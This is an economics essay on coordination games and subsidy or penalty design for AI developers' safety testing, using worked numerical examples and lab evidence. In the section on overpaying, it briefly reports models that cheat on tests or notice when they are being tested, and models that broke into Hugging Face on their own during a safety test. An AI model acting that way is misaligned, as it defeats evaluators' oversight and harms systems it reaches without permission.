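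Testing seems likely to be worth more when a model is more dangerous. A possible exception is a developer that fears its test records will be used against it in court. If it would release the model whatever the test showed, a record of a serious fault could hurt it more than not knowing about the fault, and its gain from testing might then fall as the danger rises.

The last assumption is about what developers believed before they ran any tests. If all of them had expected a danger of about 30, a developer with a signal of 55 would suspect that its signal was too high and that its rivals' signals were lower, so it would be more reluctant to test. Morris and Shin prove that as signals become more accurate, the prior matters less and the surviving strategies get arbitrarily close to the flat-prior threshold. The result can fail when signals are very noisy.

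Developers in the example have a yes-or-no choice, whereas a real developer also decides how long to test. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner showed that there is still a unique outcome with any number of players and actions, in the limit as the errors in the signals shrink to zero. With more than two actions, however, that outcome may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, which an outsider is unlikely to know.

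The signals must also stay private. In *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing* (2015), Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues let each player see a garbled version of everyone else's signal. No equilibrium then exists in which players simply compare their best estimate of the underlying state with a fixed threshold, because a rival's signal also helps predict what that rival will do. A developer that hears a rumour of a rival's alarming test result learns something about the danger, but even more about whether that rival will hold its model back. Two developers with the same estimate of the danger could therefore reasonably choose differently. Mahdavifar and colleagues did find more complicated threshold rules that form an equilibrium when the noise is large enough. Some leakage of this kind seems likely, since staff move between AI companies and talk to each other.

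### Limited liability

Perhaps no level of danger would make testing a dominant strategy, because a company can't lose more than it has. Limited liability also caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, however much damage the model does.

Suppose each developer can lose at most 60. Even at the highest danger, its net gain from testing is then 60 − 85 + 20n, which is −25 if no rival tests, −5 if one does, +15 if two do and +35 if all three do. Testing is therefore never dominant, so the elimination from above cannot start. If a developer's rivals never test, its best choice is to skip testing whatever its signal shows, so "nobody tests" is an equilibrium at every signal.

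The elimination from below still rules out testing at danger levels up to about 55. Above that level, the threshold rule and universal skipping both remain equilibria, so the developers again face two equilibria, now for the most dangerous models.

A lower cap can stop all testing. If a developer can lose at most 50, its average gain from testing under the uniform belief is at most 50 − 55 = −5. A developer at any proposed threshold would therefore rather skip, so the elimination from below continues without end and the only equilibrium is one in which nobody tests. But if a high danger were common knowledge, universal testing would be an equilibrium, because each developer would lose 25 by being the only one to skip.

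Only some of the developers need to be able to bear large losses. Suppose that two of the four have no cap on their losses, while the other two can each lose at most 60. At dangers well above 85, the two without a cap test whatever the others do. Each capped developer then has at least two testing rivals and gains at least 15 by joining them, so the elimination from above can begin again. One developer without a cap isn't enough, because a capped developer with only one testing rival is still 5 short of breaking even by testing.

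It is unclear how often this problem would arise. A large AI company could pay for most lawsuits and recalls, so the cap would matter mainly for disasters that cost more than the company is worth, which might include helping someone build a biological weapon. A small developer could reach its cap with a much more ordinary accident.

### Threshold play in the laboratory

No experiment seems to have studied a global game about safety testing with AI developers or people playing their role, but economists have tested the general theory on students, with mixed results.

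The best-known test is in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), gives the design in detail. It covers 25 sessions of 15 people in Frankfurt and Barcelona, most of them business or economics students. For each decision, players chose between a guaranteed payment of 20 or 50 and a risky option. The risky option paid Y, a number between 10 and 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The number needed fell as Y rose. In about half of the sessions everyone saw Y, and in the others each player saw a private signal within 10 of Y. The groups played 16 rounds of ten decisions and learned the results after each round.

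On average, 92% of first-time players' strategies were consistent with a sensible threshold, and the proportion was about the same with private signals as with common information. The theory predicted the levels of the thresholds less well. When the certain payment was 20 and success was relatively hard, the predicted threshold with private signals was 41.8, and the players' average was 42.0. With a certain payment of 50, the prediction was 66.0 but the average was only 57.0, so players were willing to count on each other at values where the theory predicted they would play safe.

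Common information made less difference than one would expect from a theory in which it changes the number of equilibria. Players who all saw Y settled quickly on a common threshold. A single cutoff separated the values of Y at which the risky option failed from those at which it succeeded in 24 of 26 cases, against 9 of 24 with private signals, though some blurring is inevitable when signals are random. In *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, Heinemann's later slides on the published study, the thresholds are 3.6 higher with private signals than with common information, on a scale from 10 to 90. So having several equilibria in theory didn't make the players' behaviour unpredictable, and seeing the same number helped them coordinate on the better outcome.

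Szkup and Trevino's *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games* reports a result that is more awkward for the theory. The experiment varied the accuracy of the signals given to 202 students at New York University, who played 50 rounds in fixed pairs. A player who acted paid 18 and received the value of an unknown state if the state was at least 100, or if it was positive and the other player also acted. The state had a mean and standard deviation of 50. Both players would do best to act together whenever the state was above 18. Risk dominance, the criterion that van Damme and Carlsson's theorem picks out, puts the threshold at 36, where acting breaks even if the other player is equally likely to act or not.

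| Standard deviation of the error | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold | Observed when players also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state known) | several equilibria | 22.1 | not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

The predicted thresholds rise as the signals become more accurate, because players with poor signals should rely more on the prior, which favoured acting. The observed thresholds tended to fall instead. With nearly exact signals, players moved towards the efficient threshold of 18 and away from 36. When they knew the state exactly, over 77% set their threshold at 18. With the most accurate private signals, players earned an average of 34.5; they would have earned 23.6 by following the theory.

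Players' stated beliefs suggest why. They estimated the state fairly well, but compared with the theory they were too optimistic about their partners when signals were accurate and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. Szkup and Trevino call these biases "sentiments" and show that a model containing them can fit the data. They built the model after seeing the pattern, then ran the sessions with stated beliefs to test it. If developers reacted the same way, better tests would encourage them to test at lower levels of danger, by making each more confident that the others would test too. This extrapolates from students who played the same partner dozens of times and saw the result after every round. It may still be more reliable than it seems, because thresholds were also close to the efficient one in a check where players had a new partner every round.

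### Endless reasoning and a simple rule

One objection to the theory is that nobody reasons through endless rounds of elimination. Heinemann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people failed to reason beyond about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. In the example, with a standard deviation of 5, three rounds would establish only that developers test above 67.7 and skip below 42.3, leaving the wide range in between unresolved. More accurate signals require more rounds, because each round moves the bounds a shorter distance. Bringing the upper bound within 1 of the threshold takes 13 rounds when the standard deviation is 5, but only 6 when it is 15.

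Morris and Shin reply that players can arrive at the same behaviour without reasoning this way. Each player can follow a simple rule, which is to estimate the danger from its signal, treat every possible number of testing rivals as equally likely, and choose the better action. A developer with a signal of 65 that follows this rule expects a gain of 10 from testing, so it tests. Its belief about its rivals is wrong, since given that signal each rival has about a 92% chance of testing in equilibrium, but the error doesn't change the decision. The rule gives the equilibrium action at every signal because the gain from testing rises with the danger.

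Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, provide evidence on how well this rule works against real people. They asked 260 people to choose between a certain payment and a gamble that paid 15 euros only if enough of their group also chose it. Each decision was a one-off, without feedback. For example, if 5 people in a group of 7 had to choose the gamble for it to pay, the uniform belief gives a 3 in 7 chance of success, and so favours the gamble if the certain payment is less than about 6.43 euros. For most participants, following the theory's solution would have given a higher expected utility than any other strategy the experimenters considered.

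That makes the rule good advice, but is weaker evidence that people follow it. Most participants were too pessimistic when success required a third of the others to join and too optimistic when it required two thirds or all of them. In the earlier experiment with common information, players' choices best fitted a belief that each of the others had about a two-thirds chance of taking the risky option. The experimenters arrived at that figure only after looking at the data.

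The threshold for the four developers is quite sensitive to these beliefs. If each developer thinks that any given rival has an even chance of testing, whatever the signal, the threshold is 55, as in the theory. If they put the chance at two thirds, the threshold falls to 45. If they put it at one third, perhaps because they have watched each other rush out models, they will not test until the danger reaches 65.

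## The size of an equal subsidy for every developer

With private signals, the four developers in the example skip testing whenever the danger is below 55. A regulator that wants them to test models below that level has to make testing pay better, and the simplest way is to promise the same sum to every developer that tests. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) gives a theorem for how large that sum has to be. The theorem assumes that testing is a strategic complement, as does the result that private signals leave a single equilibrium.

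### Heijmans's theorem

In Heijmans's game, each of N players chooses whether to act. A player that acts receives x, the unknown state of the world, plus a spillover w(n), which grows with the number n of other players that act. A player that does nothing receives a fixed amount c, which it gives up by acting. Each player sees only a private signal of x. A planner, such as a government, chooses a target threshold x̃ and wants every player to act when its signal is above x̃ and do nothing when it is below. The planner wants this to be the only equilibrium, a requirement economists call unique implementation, because it cannot persuade the players to leave a worse one.

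The planner offers a subsidy to each player that acts. It has to announce the offers publicly, so that every player knows what the others are offered, and it has to be able to see who acts. The subsidy can't depend on what the other players do. It also can't depend on the state x, so the planner must commit to it before anyone knows x.

Early commitment matters because a planner that had already seen x would reveal information about it through the size of the subsidy. Heijmans cites a 2006 result by Angeletos and colleagues that such information can bring back multiple equilibria. Congress would meet the early-commitment condition if it fixed a testing subsidy before a generation of models existed. If the government instead raised the subsidy after an alarming result on its classified benchmark, developers would take the increase as news about the danger.

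Under these conditions, exactly one subsidy achieves each target. When the signals are accurate, it is very close to

**s = c − x̃ − [w(0) + w(1) + … + w(N − 1)]/N**

The subsidy equals the cost of acting, c, minus the target threshold, x̃, minus the average spillover over every possible number of acting rivals from 0 to N − 1. The average weights each number equally because of the uniform belief. Without the subsidy, a player whose signal is exactly x̃ expects to get x̃ plus the average spillover if it acts, and c if it doesn't. The subsidy makes up the difference, so this player is indifferent and the threshold is x̃. With a flat prior and symmetric errors, the theorem holds however noisy the signals are. Noisy signals combined with an informative prior are a harder case.

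Heijmans introduces the idea with a two-player project that succeeds only if both take part. Suppose taking part costs each player 60, success is worth 100 to each, and the planner wants both to join whenever staying out is worth less than nothing. If the players knew the state exactly, each could refuse because it expected the other to refuse, so the planner would have to pay one of them the full 60. That player would then join whatever the other did, and the other would follow. With private signals, the formula gives a subsidy of 60 − 100/2 = 10 for each player.

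### A subsidy of 53

In the example, the net gain from testing is x − 85 + 20n, where n is the number of rivals that test. A developer's choice depends only on this difference between its two payoffs, so c is 85 and w(n) is 20n. The average spillover is (0 + 20 + 40 + 60)/4 = 30, so the subsidy is 55 − x̃.

The target depends on what testing is worth to everyone else. Suppose that each test brings outsiders four times the developer's own benefit, for instance by preventing harm to people who couldn't have sued. Universal testing then creates benefits of 5x per developer at a direct cost of 10, since nobody loses customers to a rival that skips. It is worth its cost once x reaches 2. The subsidy for that target is 85 − 2 − 30 = 53 for each developer, or 212 in all. (These figures are as illustrative as the rest of the example.)

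The 53 has three parts:

- **30 for strategic uncertainty.** This lowers the threshold from 55 to 25, the lowest danger at which universal testing would be an equilibrium if the danger were common knowledge.
- **15 for the gain from undercutting rivals that test.** This lowers the threshold from 25 to 10, through the range in which the developers face a prisoner's dilemma.
- **8 for harm to outsiders.** Below 10, a test costs a developer more than it is worth to that developer, but between 2 and 10 it is still worth its cost to society.

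More than half of the subsidy is needed only because the developers doubt that their rivals will test. If they were certain that their rivals would test, 23 each would be enough.

Only a small part of the subsidy is for the benefit to outsiders, and that part stays small even if the harm to them is much greater. If outsiders gained nothing from a test, the target would be 10 and the subsidy 45. If they gained a hundred times the developer's benefit, the target would be about 0.1 and the subsidy just under 55. A regulator can therefore set this subsidy without a good estimate of the harm to outsiders.

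It does need a good estimate of the effects of competition. If a tester loses a to each rival that skips and a skipper gains b on each rival that tests, the formula becomes

**s = 10 + 1.5(a + b) − x̃**

The theorem requires a to be greater than b, but the subsidy depends on their sum. With a and b both equal to 15, the subsidy is still 53. The formula fails if b is greater than a. With a = 5 and b = 25, a subsidy of 53 would leave two developers testing and two skipping when the danger is just above 2. Getting all four to test would take a subsidy of 83 each.

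### Why the subsidy can stay below dominance

Paying each developer 83 would make testing dominant above a danger of 2 in the original example, at a total cost of 332. The theorem's payment is 53, which is 30 less per developer. With that payment, a developer at a danger of 2 loses 30 by testing alone and 10 by testing with one rival, but gains 10 if two rivals test and 30 if all three do. These four outcomes average zero, so under the uniform belief a developer tests at any signal above 2.

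Repeated elimination leads to the same threshold. The subsidy moves both dominance regions down by 53, so testing is dominant above 32 instead of 85, and elimination from above starts at 32. If the signals have a standard deviation of 5, the first four rounds lower this bound to 24.1, 18.7, 14.7 and 11.8, and it converges to 2. Heijmans calls this the unraveling effect. A subsidy to one player makes acting more attractive to the others, which makes it more attractive to the first player again.

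This is why the offers have to be public. Suppose the regulator told each developer privately about its own subsidy of 53, and each thought it was the only one to get an offer. It would expect its rivals to skip below 55, as before, so it would test alone between 32 and 55 and skip below 32. The same subsidy would lower the threshold by 23 instead of 53.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to subsidies of this kind. In *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, Heijmans and Suetens (2025) compared subsidies that make the efficient equilibrium risk dominant with "divide-and-conquer" subsidies, which rely on some players acting whatever the others do, so that the rest will follow. The risk-dominance subsidies increased coordination more effectively or at a lower cost.

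Real developers might still be too pessimistic about whether their rivals will test. If each developer, whatever its own signal, puts the chance that any given rival will test at one third, a subsidy of 53 gives a threshold of 12, and lowering the threshold to 2 would take a subsidy of 63. If each puts the chance at two thirds, a subsidy of 43 would be enough to lower it to 2.

### When only one dominance region is left

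For the theorem, Heijmans assumes that even after the subsidy has moved both boundaries, x can be high enough to make acting dominant or low enough to make doing nothing dominant. With a subsidy of 53 for each developer, skipping testing is dominant only when x is below 25 − 53 = −28. For x to be that low, testing would have to harm the developer by more than 28 before counting its cost, perhaps by producing records that help people sue the developer. If the danger can't fall below zero, any subsidy above 25 removes the region where skipping is dominant.

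The elimination from above doesn't need the lower region, so developers still test whenever their signals are above about 2, in every equilibrium. This is the part of the result that a safety regulator cares about. But the regulator loses the guarantee that developers will skip testing when their signals are below 2. Even when the danger is zero, a developer whose three rivals all test gains 28 by testing too, so "everyone tests every model" becomes an equilibrium alongside the threshold rule. The regulator might then pay 212 for unnecessary tests.

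The upper region matters more, and a subsidy can restore it where limited liability has removed it. Without a subsidy, a developer that can lose at most 60 would be 25 worse off testing alone, even at the highest danger. With the subsidy of 53, it would be 28 better off, and any developer that can lose more than 32 would also gain. But if none of the four could lose more than 20, each would still be 12 worse off testing alone, however dangerous the models were. All four skipping tests would then remain an equilibrium at every level of danger, regardless of confidence in the signals. Removing that equilibrium would take a subsidy above 65.

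### Paying too much or too little

Too large a subsidy wastes public money, and Heijmans proves that it also makes players coordinate on acting when all of them would be better off doing nothing. The planner can't avoid this risk entirely, because it commits to a subsidy before it knows whether acting will be the efficient choice.

Applied literally, that result would put the limit at 30 for each developer. Heijmans counts only the players' own payoffs, before subsidies, and assumes that a player that does nothing gets the same payoff whatever the others do. In such a game, universal testing would be efficient when the danger exceeds 25. The example differs in both respects, because developers that skip testing gain at the expense of those that test, and outsiders benefit from tests. These differences add 15 and 8 to the limit, bringing it to 53. This limit is much less certain than one that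 depends only on the players' payoffs, because it rests on a judgement about outsiders.

Because the threshold is 55 − s, each unit of error in the subsidy moves the threshold by one unit. Errors about competition have a larger effect. If a tester loses 35 instead of 25 to each rival that skips testing, the correct subsidy rises by 15. The table shows how the correct subsidy changes as one assumption changes at a time, and what happens if the regulator still pays 53.

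| Changed assumption | Threshold the regulator wants | Subsidy that achieves it | Threshold if it pays 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 53 | 2 |
| Tests bring outsiders no benefit | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| Waiting for each tested model costs customers 40 | 10 | 45 | 2 |
| A tester loses 35 to each rival that skips | 2 | 68 | 17 |
| A skipper gains 15 on each rival that tests | 2 | 68 | 17 |
| The benefit of coordination (60) comes only if all four test | 2 | 68 | 17 |
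| A test costs 30 directly | 6 | 69 | 22 |

Whether it is safer to pay too much or too little depends on what a needless test costs. In the original example, a subsidy of 63 would lead developers to test every model, including some with no danger, and waste at most 10 per developer, or 40 in all. A subsidy of 43 would put the threshold at 12, and four developers with models just below it would skip tests worth a net 200 to society in total. The regulator should therefore err on the high side in this example. But the example leaves out the cost to customers of waiting for a useful model. If that cost is 40 per model, the best subsidy is 45, and paying 10 too much or 10 too little could each do up to 200 in damage.

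Heijmans's historical example of this kind of mistake is nuclear power. Captain Hyman Rickover of the US Navy preferred light-water reactors, and his preference drove their early development. They came to dominate the industry, although there is now evidence that two other designs he knew of were better. A testing subsidy could have a similar effect if it paid for one fixed set of tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes models that score so highly on routine cyber tests that testers no longer learn much from the results, and models that increasingly cheat or notice when someone is testing them. Developers that earn 53 by running the old tests would have a reason to keep running them.

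The formula also doesn't account for harm during testing. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. A subsidy for delaying release doesn't address that danger, and longer testing could increase it.

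### A penalty for skipping

A penalty of 53 for skipping gives the same incentives as a subsidy of 53 for testing. Heijmans notes that any subsidy is equivalent in this way to an equal tax on doing nothing, since a player's choice depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. The penalty therefore moves the thresholds and dominance regions in the same way as the subsidy. A regulator could combine the two, for example by paying 20 to developers that test and charging 33 to those that skip.

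The difference lies in who pays. The table assumes accurate signals and that developers skip below the threshold of 2.

| Danger (x) | Choice under either policy | Each developer's payoff with no policy | With the subsidy | With the penalty | Effect on the public budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all skip | 0 | 0 | −53 | subsidy: 0; penalty: +212 |
| 5 | all test | 0 | 48 | −5 | subsidy: −212; penalty: 0 |
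| 20 | all test | 0 | 63 | 10 | subsidy: −212; penalty: 0 |
| 70 | all test | 60 | 113 | 60 | subsidy: −212; penalty: 0 |

Developers pay no fines under an effective penalty, because they all test above the threshold. Between 10 and 55, the penalty leaves them better off than no policy, because it gets them all to test. Above 55 they would have tested anyway, so the subsidy is a windfall. But at very low danger, developers pay the penalty for releasing models that didn't need testing.

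The two policies would also affect which companies build models. If a subsidy is paid for each release, a developer could split one model into several releases to collect several payments. A penalty discourages small companies from entering, and a company can't pay more than it has. In the United States, a penalty would need a new law, since the June executive order leaves testing formally voluntary. Policymakers may be able to avoid the cost of subsidies without using a penalty. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans (2022) designs climate subsidies that cost the policymaker nothing in equilibrium.

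Both policies work only if the regulator can tell who tested. A developer that ran a token test over a weekend could claim the subsidy of 53, or escape the penalty, while losing hardly any time to its rivals. The regulator would need someone to check how thorough each test was, and the formula doesn't include the cost of those checks.

### What a delay might cost

The example's figures are invented, but published revenue gives a rough idea of the real ones. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from the company's securities filing, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. That is about $185 million a day, or $1.3 billion a week. A week's delay should cost a developer much less than a week's revenue, though, because it keeps selling its old models while it holds back the new one.

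The growth in revenue is a better guide. Suppose, as an illustration, that a model released on the first day of the quarter produced the whole $5.4 billion increase. Each day of delay would then have cost about $59 million in sales, or roughly $410 million a week. At the 15% adjusted operating margin that Nolan reports, a week's delay would have cost about $62 million in profit. The loss could be higher if the company had already paid for computing power it couldn't use during the delay, or lower if its older models would have produced much of the growth anyway.

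The length of testing is easier to document. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled public statements with an AI model's help and spot-checked the results. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, while the evaluator METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI regards at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access that OpenAI gave an outside tester at between two and three weeks. A developer may also prepare its launch during these access periods, so testing could delay the release by less time or not at all.

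In the example, a developer that tests while all three rivals skip loses 75 to them. If the units are millions of dollars, this loss is close to the lower estimate for one week of delay. A four-week delay, about the European minimum, would cost between $250 million and $1.6 billion on the same assumptions. If every cost in the example were 20 times larger, the target and the subsidy would be too, and the regulator would have to promise about $1.1 billion to each developer, or $4.2 billion in all, for one round of releases. Subsidies this large make a penalty look more practical, particularly for a company with $146.6 billion in liquidity, the figure Nolan gives for Anthropic.

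But rivals may not capture all the sales that a developer loses by delaying. If all four developers delay, some customers buy later, and each developer bears that loss whether or not its rivals test. In the example, this part of the loss belongs in the direct cost of 10, which may therefore be too low.

### The direct cost and who bears it

Published figures on the direct cost of a test are scarce. Axios reports that a serious, unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models must find and exploit such flaws, and its chief executive, Chris Canal, said it would have to outbid the Russian and North Korean governments for them. At those prices, a test built on 100 flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million before computing costs, though testers could use it on more than one model.

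Public budgets suggest a similar scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. If the institute tested ten models a year and did nothing else, testing each one would cost £6.6 million. It also does a good deal of research, so this figure probably overstates its spending per model, but the figure covers only one of several testers. The example's direct cost of $10 million is therefore believable for the testing itself.

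Governments already provide some of this testing in kind. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). The center and its British counterpart had already tested an OpenAI model. If government testers did all the work for free, each developer in the example would save 10, and the threshold would fall from 55 to 45. The other 43 of the subsidy would still be needed, because free testing doesn't compensate a developer for the customers it loses while it waits.

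Philanthropy and the developers pay for most of the rest, Brundage and colleagues report. The developers' share should grow, since the six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire their own auditors, according to Stan. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they assess may approve whatever they see. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that outside testers have to stay on a company's good side because access is voluntary. This is a serious weakness for a subsidy, which would give both the developer and its auditor a reason to call a token test a real one. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives, including payments by insurers, an industry-wide levy and a pool of money run by a regulator. They don't recommend any of them yet, since there is little evidence on how well they work. With a levy or a regulator's pool,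 the auditor would at least not depend on the developer for its fee, so the regulator would have better grounds for believing that the test took place.

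## Subsidies that are conditional, unequal or incomplete

The equal subsidy of 53 brings the testing threshold down to 2 at a total cost of 212, of which 120 is needed only because developers doubt that their rivals will test. A regulator could try to deal with this doubt in other ways, by paying some developers more than others, by paying only when rivals skip testing, or by letting developers see each other test. (All figures for the four developers remain illustrative.)

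### Paying developers in order

Suppose the regulator publicly promises the four developers, A, B, C and D, payments of 83, 63, 43 and 23 for testing. At any danger above 2, A gains by testing even if nobody else does. B can work this out, and A's test is worth 20 to B, so B needs only 63. C can expect A and B to test, so it needs only 43, and D can expect all three to test, so it needs only 23. Economists call this arrangement divide and conquer. The payments total 212, the same as the equal subsidy.

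The idea comes from the study of contracts between one party and many others whose choices affect each other. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, examined what happens when the one party can't steer the others to its preferred equilibrium, or can't offer them different terms. Both restrictions are expensive in the example if the danger is common knowledge. A regulator that could choose the equilibrium would need to pay each developer only 23, or 92 in total. Without that power, it would need to pay 212 in total, using divide and conquer. If it also had to treat developers equally, it would have to pay each one 83, or 332 in total, because with any smaller payment, all of them skipping testing would still be an equilibrium at dangers just above 2. Winter (2004), as Heijmans recounts it, studied teams and concluded that the best scheme never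 rewards two agents equally, even if they are identical.

With private signals, the equal subsidy costs 212 instead of 332, so treating everyone equally no longer costs extra. Heijmans (2024) shows more generally, in *Equity and Efficiency*, that as uncertainty about payoffs vanishes, the cost of a scheme that treats everyone alike converges to the cost of the best discriminatory one.

The totals match because of a restriction on what developers can believe about each other. Sákovics and Steiner (2012), in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, start with two players, each of whom acts when its signal is above its own threshold. When each player's signal is exactly at its threshold, the probabilities they assign to each other acting add up to one. Four developers form six pairs, so the numbers of testing rivals they expect at their thresholds add up to six, however the regulator divides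 the money. Each testing rival is worth 20, so these expectations reduce the bill by 120, from 332 to 212. Under the equal subsidy, each developer expects 1.5 rivals to test. Under divide and conquer, A expects none, B one, C two and D three. Sákovics and Steiner describe optimism as a resource in fixed supply that a policy can only move from one player to another.

Many intermediate schemes cost the same. Heijmans gives a formula for a planner that wants some players to start acting at a lower state than others. If the target state for A and B is very slightly below that for C and D, the formula gives subsidies of 73 each to A and B and 33 each to C and D, which again total 212. With four slightly different targets, it gives the divide-and-conquer subsidies of 83, 63, 43 and 23.

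The schemes differ in how much each developer gains. At a danger of 20, each developer earns 10 before subsidies when everyone tests. The equal subsidy raises this to 63 for each of them, while divide and conquer raises it to 93 for A and 33 for D. The regulator would be giving A 60 more than D, a direct competitor, for the same work. It could change the order with each generation of models, so that every developer received an average of 53 over four generations. Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, suggests "early bird" offers, which reward the first to act or those who act by a set date. These offers at least give every developer the same chance of the larger payments.

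Divide and conquer has an advantage when developers expect each other to skip testing. At a danger of 5, a developer with a subsidy of 53 would lose 27 by testing alone, so it skips if it is convinced that the others will. A, with a subsidy of 83, still tests, and B, C and D then have reason to follow. Chan proves in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* that, for a large class of games, such a scheme is optimal under every equilibrium selection rule more pessimistic than potential maximisation. Accurate private signals lead to potential maximisation in games like the example.

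The order also has to be public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can see all the offers, but not when each agent sees only its own and a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about the others' offers. If B is offered 63 and doesn't know that A was offered 83, B has no special reason to expect A to test.

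### Which developer to pay first

If the developers are identical, the order in which the regulator pays them affects only fairness. Suppose instead that A is a market leader with loyal customers, so it loses only 10 to each rival that skips testing, while each of the others loses 40 if A skips. The others still lose 25 to each other, and a developer that skips still gains 5 from each rival that tests. If the regulator starts with A, it pays 38 to A and then 63, 43 and 23 to the others, or 167 in all. If it leaves A until last, it pays 98, 78 and 58 to the others and 23 to A, or 257 in all. Heijmans's formula for getting all four to start testing at the same level of danger gives 30.5 to A and 60.5 to each of the others, or 212 in all. That is 45 more than the cheapest scheme, which is consistent with Heijmans's claim of equal costs only for symmetric agents.

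Sákovics and Steiner's model explains why A should come first. In the model, many investors decide whether to put money into a project that succeeds if enough of them join, and a planner wants to achieve a given chance of success as cheaply as possible. The planner should rank investors, putting first those whose participation has a large effect on the project but who gain little from its success. It should then reimburse the full cost of each investor down the ranking until it reaches its goal, and give the rest nothing. Investors with a lot to gain don't need a subsidy, because they respond strongly when others join. Shopping malls follow the same principle when they give rent discounts to department stores, which bring customers to the smaller shops but depend little on those shops for their own sales.

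In Sákovics and Steiner's model, neither an investor's own costs nor the accuracy of its information affects its priority for a subsidy. The planner therefore shouldn't automatically start with investors who are nearly willing to invest anyway. Applied to AI, this would mean that having the best tests of danger doesn't make a developer a better target. But each investor in the model is tiny, whereas AI has a handful of very large developers, and Sákovics and Steiner note that large players can have an influence that their analysis leaves out.

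Sákovics and Steiner fully subsidise a few players, while Heijmans partly subsidises all of them. Heijmans attributes the difference to what the planner knows. In Sákovics and Steiner's model, investing together is always efficient, so nothing is lost if a few investors get their costs back and invest whatever happens. Heijmans's planner must commit before knowing whether the action is worth taking. If a regulator covered A's whole loss of 85 from testing alone, A would test even a model with almost no danger. That would be a mistake if, for example, customers lost 40 by waiting for each tested model, because the regulator would then want testing only above a danger of 10.

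This can't be the whole explanation, because a payment of 75 would make A test above 10 and still let it skip testing below 10. The two models also have different requirements for a policy. Heijmans requires every player to have exactly the same threshold, which only one set of payments can achieve. Sákovics and Steiner let thresholds differ by about the size of the errors in the signals, and then look for the cheapest scheme. If the signals are accurate, that difference in thresholds doesn't matter to a safety regulator, so the case for equal payments to unequal developers rests more on fairness than on the theorem.

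### Subsidising one developer's computing power

A government could also favour one developer without asking it to test. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, a developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. Higher performance can make a given level of safety harder to achieve, and the parameter θ measures this effect.

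When the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing power used for it, and β measures the same for performance. If α and β both equal 0.5, the critical value of θ is 1, and doubling the computing power used for both safety and performance makes the system less safe when θ is above that value.

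A small subsidy for a single developer can reduce safety, because it mostly intensifies the race. A large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because the favoured developer is so far ahead that it can put its resources into safety, and its rivals have practically no chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues also find that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes the outcome less safe, while subsidising one that is much more safety-conscious typically makes it safer.

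The payment of 83 to A encourages the others to test, whereas the computing subsidy protects the public by making the others unable to compete. The subsidy's effect also depends on a fixed prize for winning. Jensen and colleagues caution that the result could change if developers value performance for its own sake, for example because they want advanced AI sooner. A leader with no rivals left would then still have a reason to hurry. Their model also doesn't let developers enter or leave the race, but a subsidy large enough to end competition seems likely to drive some of them out.

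### Paying only when rivals skip

Insurance may be the cheapest way to deal with developers' doubts about their rivals. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans considers a clean technology that costs each adopter less as more players adopt it. The policymaker promises to pay each adopter the difference between its actual cost and its cost if everyone had adopted. Each player can then decide as if all the others will adopt. If they do, the difference is zero and the policymaker pays nothing.

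In the example, the regulator would pay a developer that tests 20 for each rival that skips. If n rivals test, the net gain from testing becomes

**x − 85 + 20n + 20(3 − n) = x − 25**

A developer's gain from testing no longer depends on how many rivals test, so it doesn't have to guess what they will do. A further subsidy of 23 for every test lowers the threshold from 25 to 2. When all four developers test, the regulator pays 92 instead of 212. If it instead charges developers 23 for skipping the test, it pays nothing when all four test. Heijmans combines these network subsidies with a tax in this way.

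Such a guarantee is useful only if developers believe the government would honour it. The table shows how much the government would owe, depending on how many developers test.

| Developers that test | Equal subsidy of 53 | 23 each, plus 20 for each rival that skips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 83 |
| 2 | 106 | 126 |
| 3 | 159 | 129 |
| 4 | 212 | 92 |

The government could owe at most 129 under the guarantee, well below the 212 it would pay under the equal subsidy if the policy worked. A legislature could therefore put 129 in a fund beforehand, so developers wouldn't have to trust a later government to find the money.

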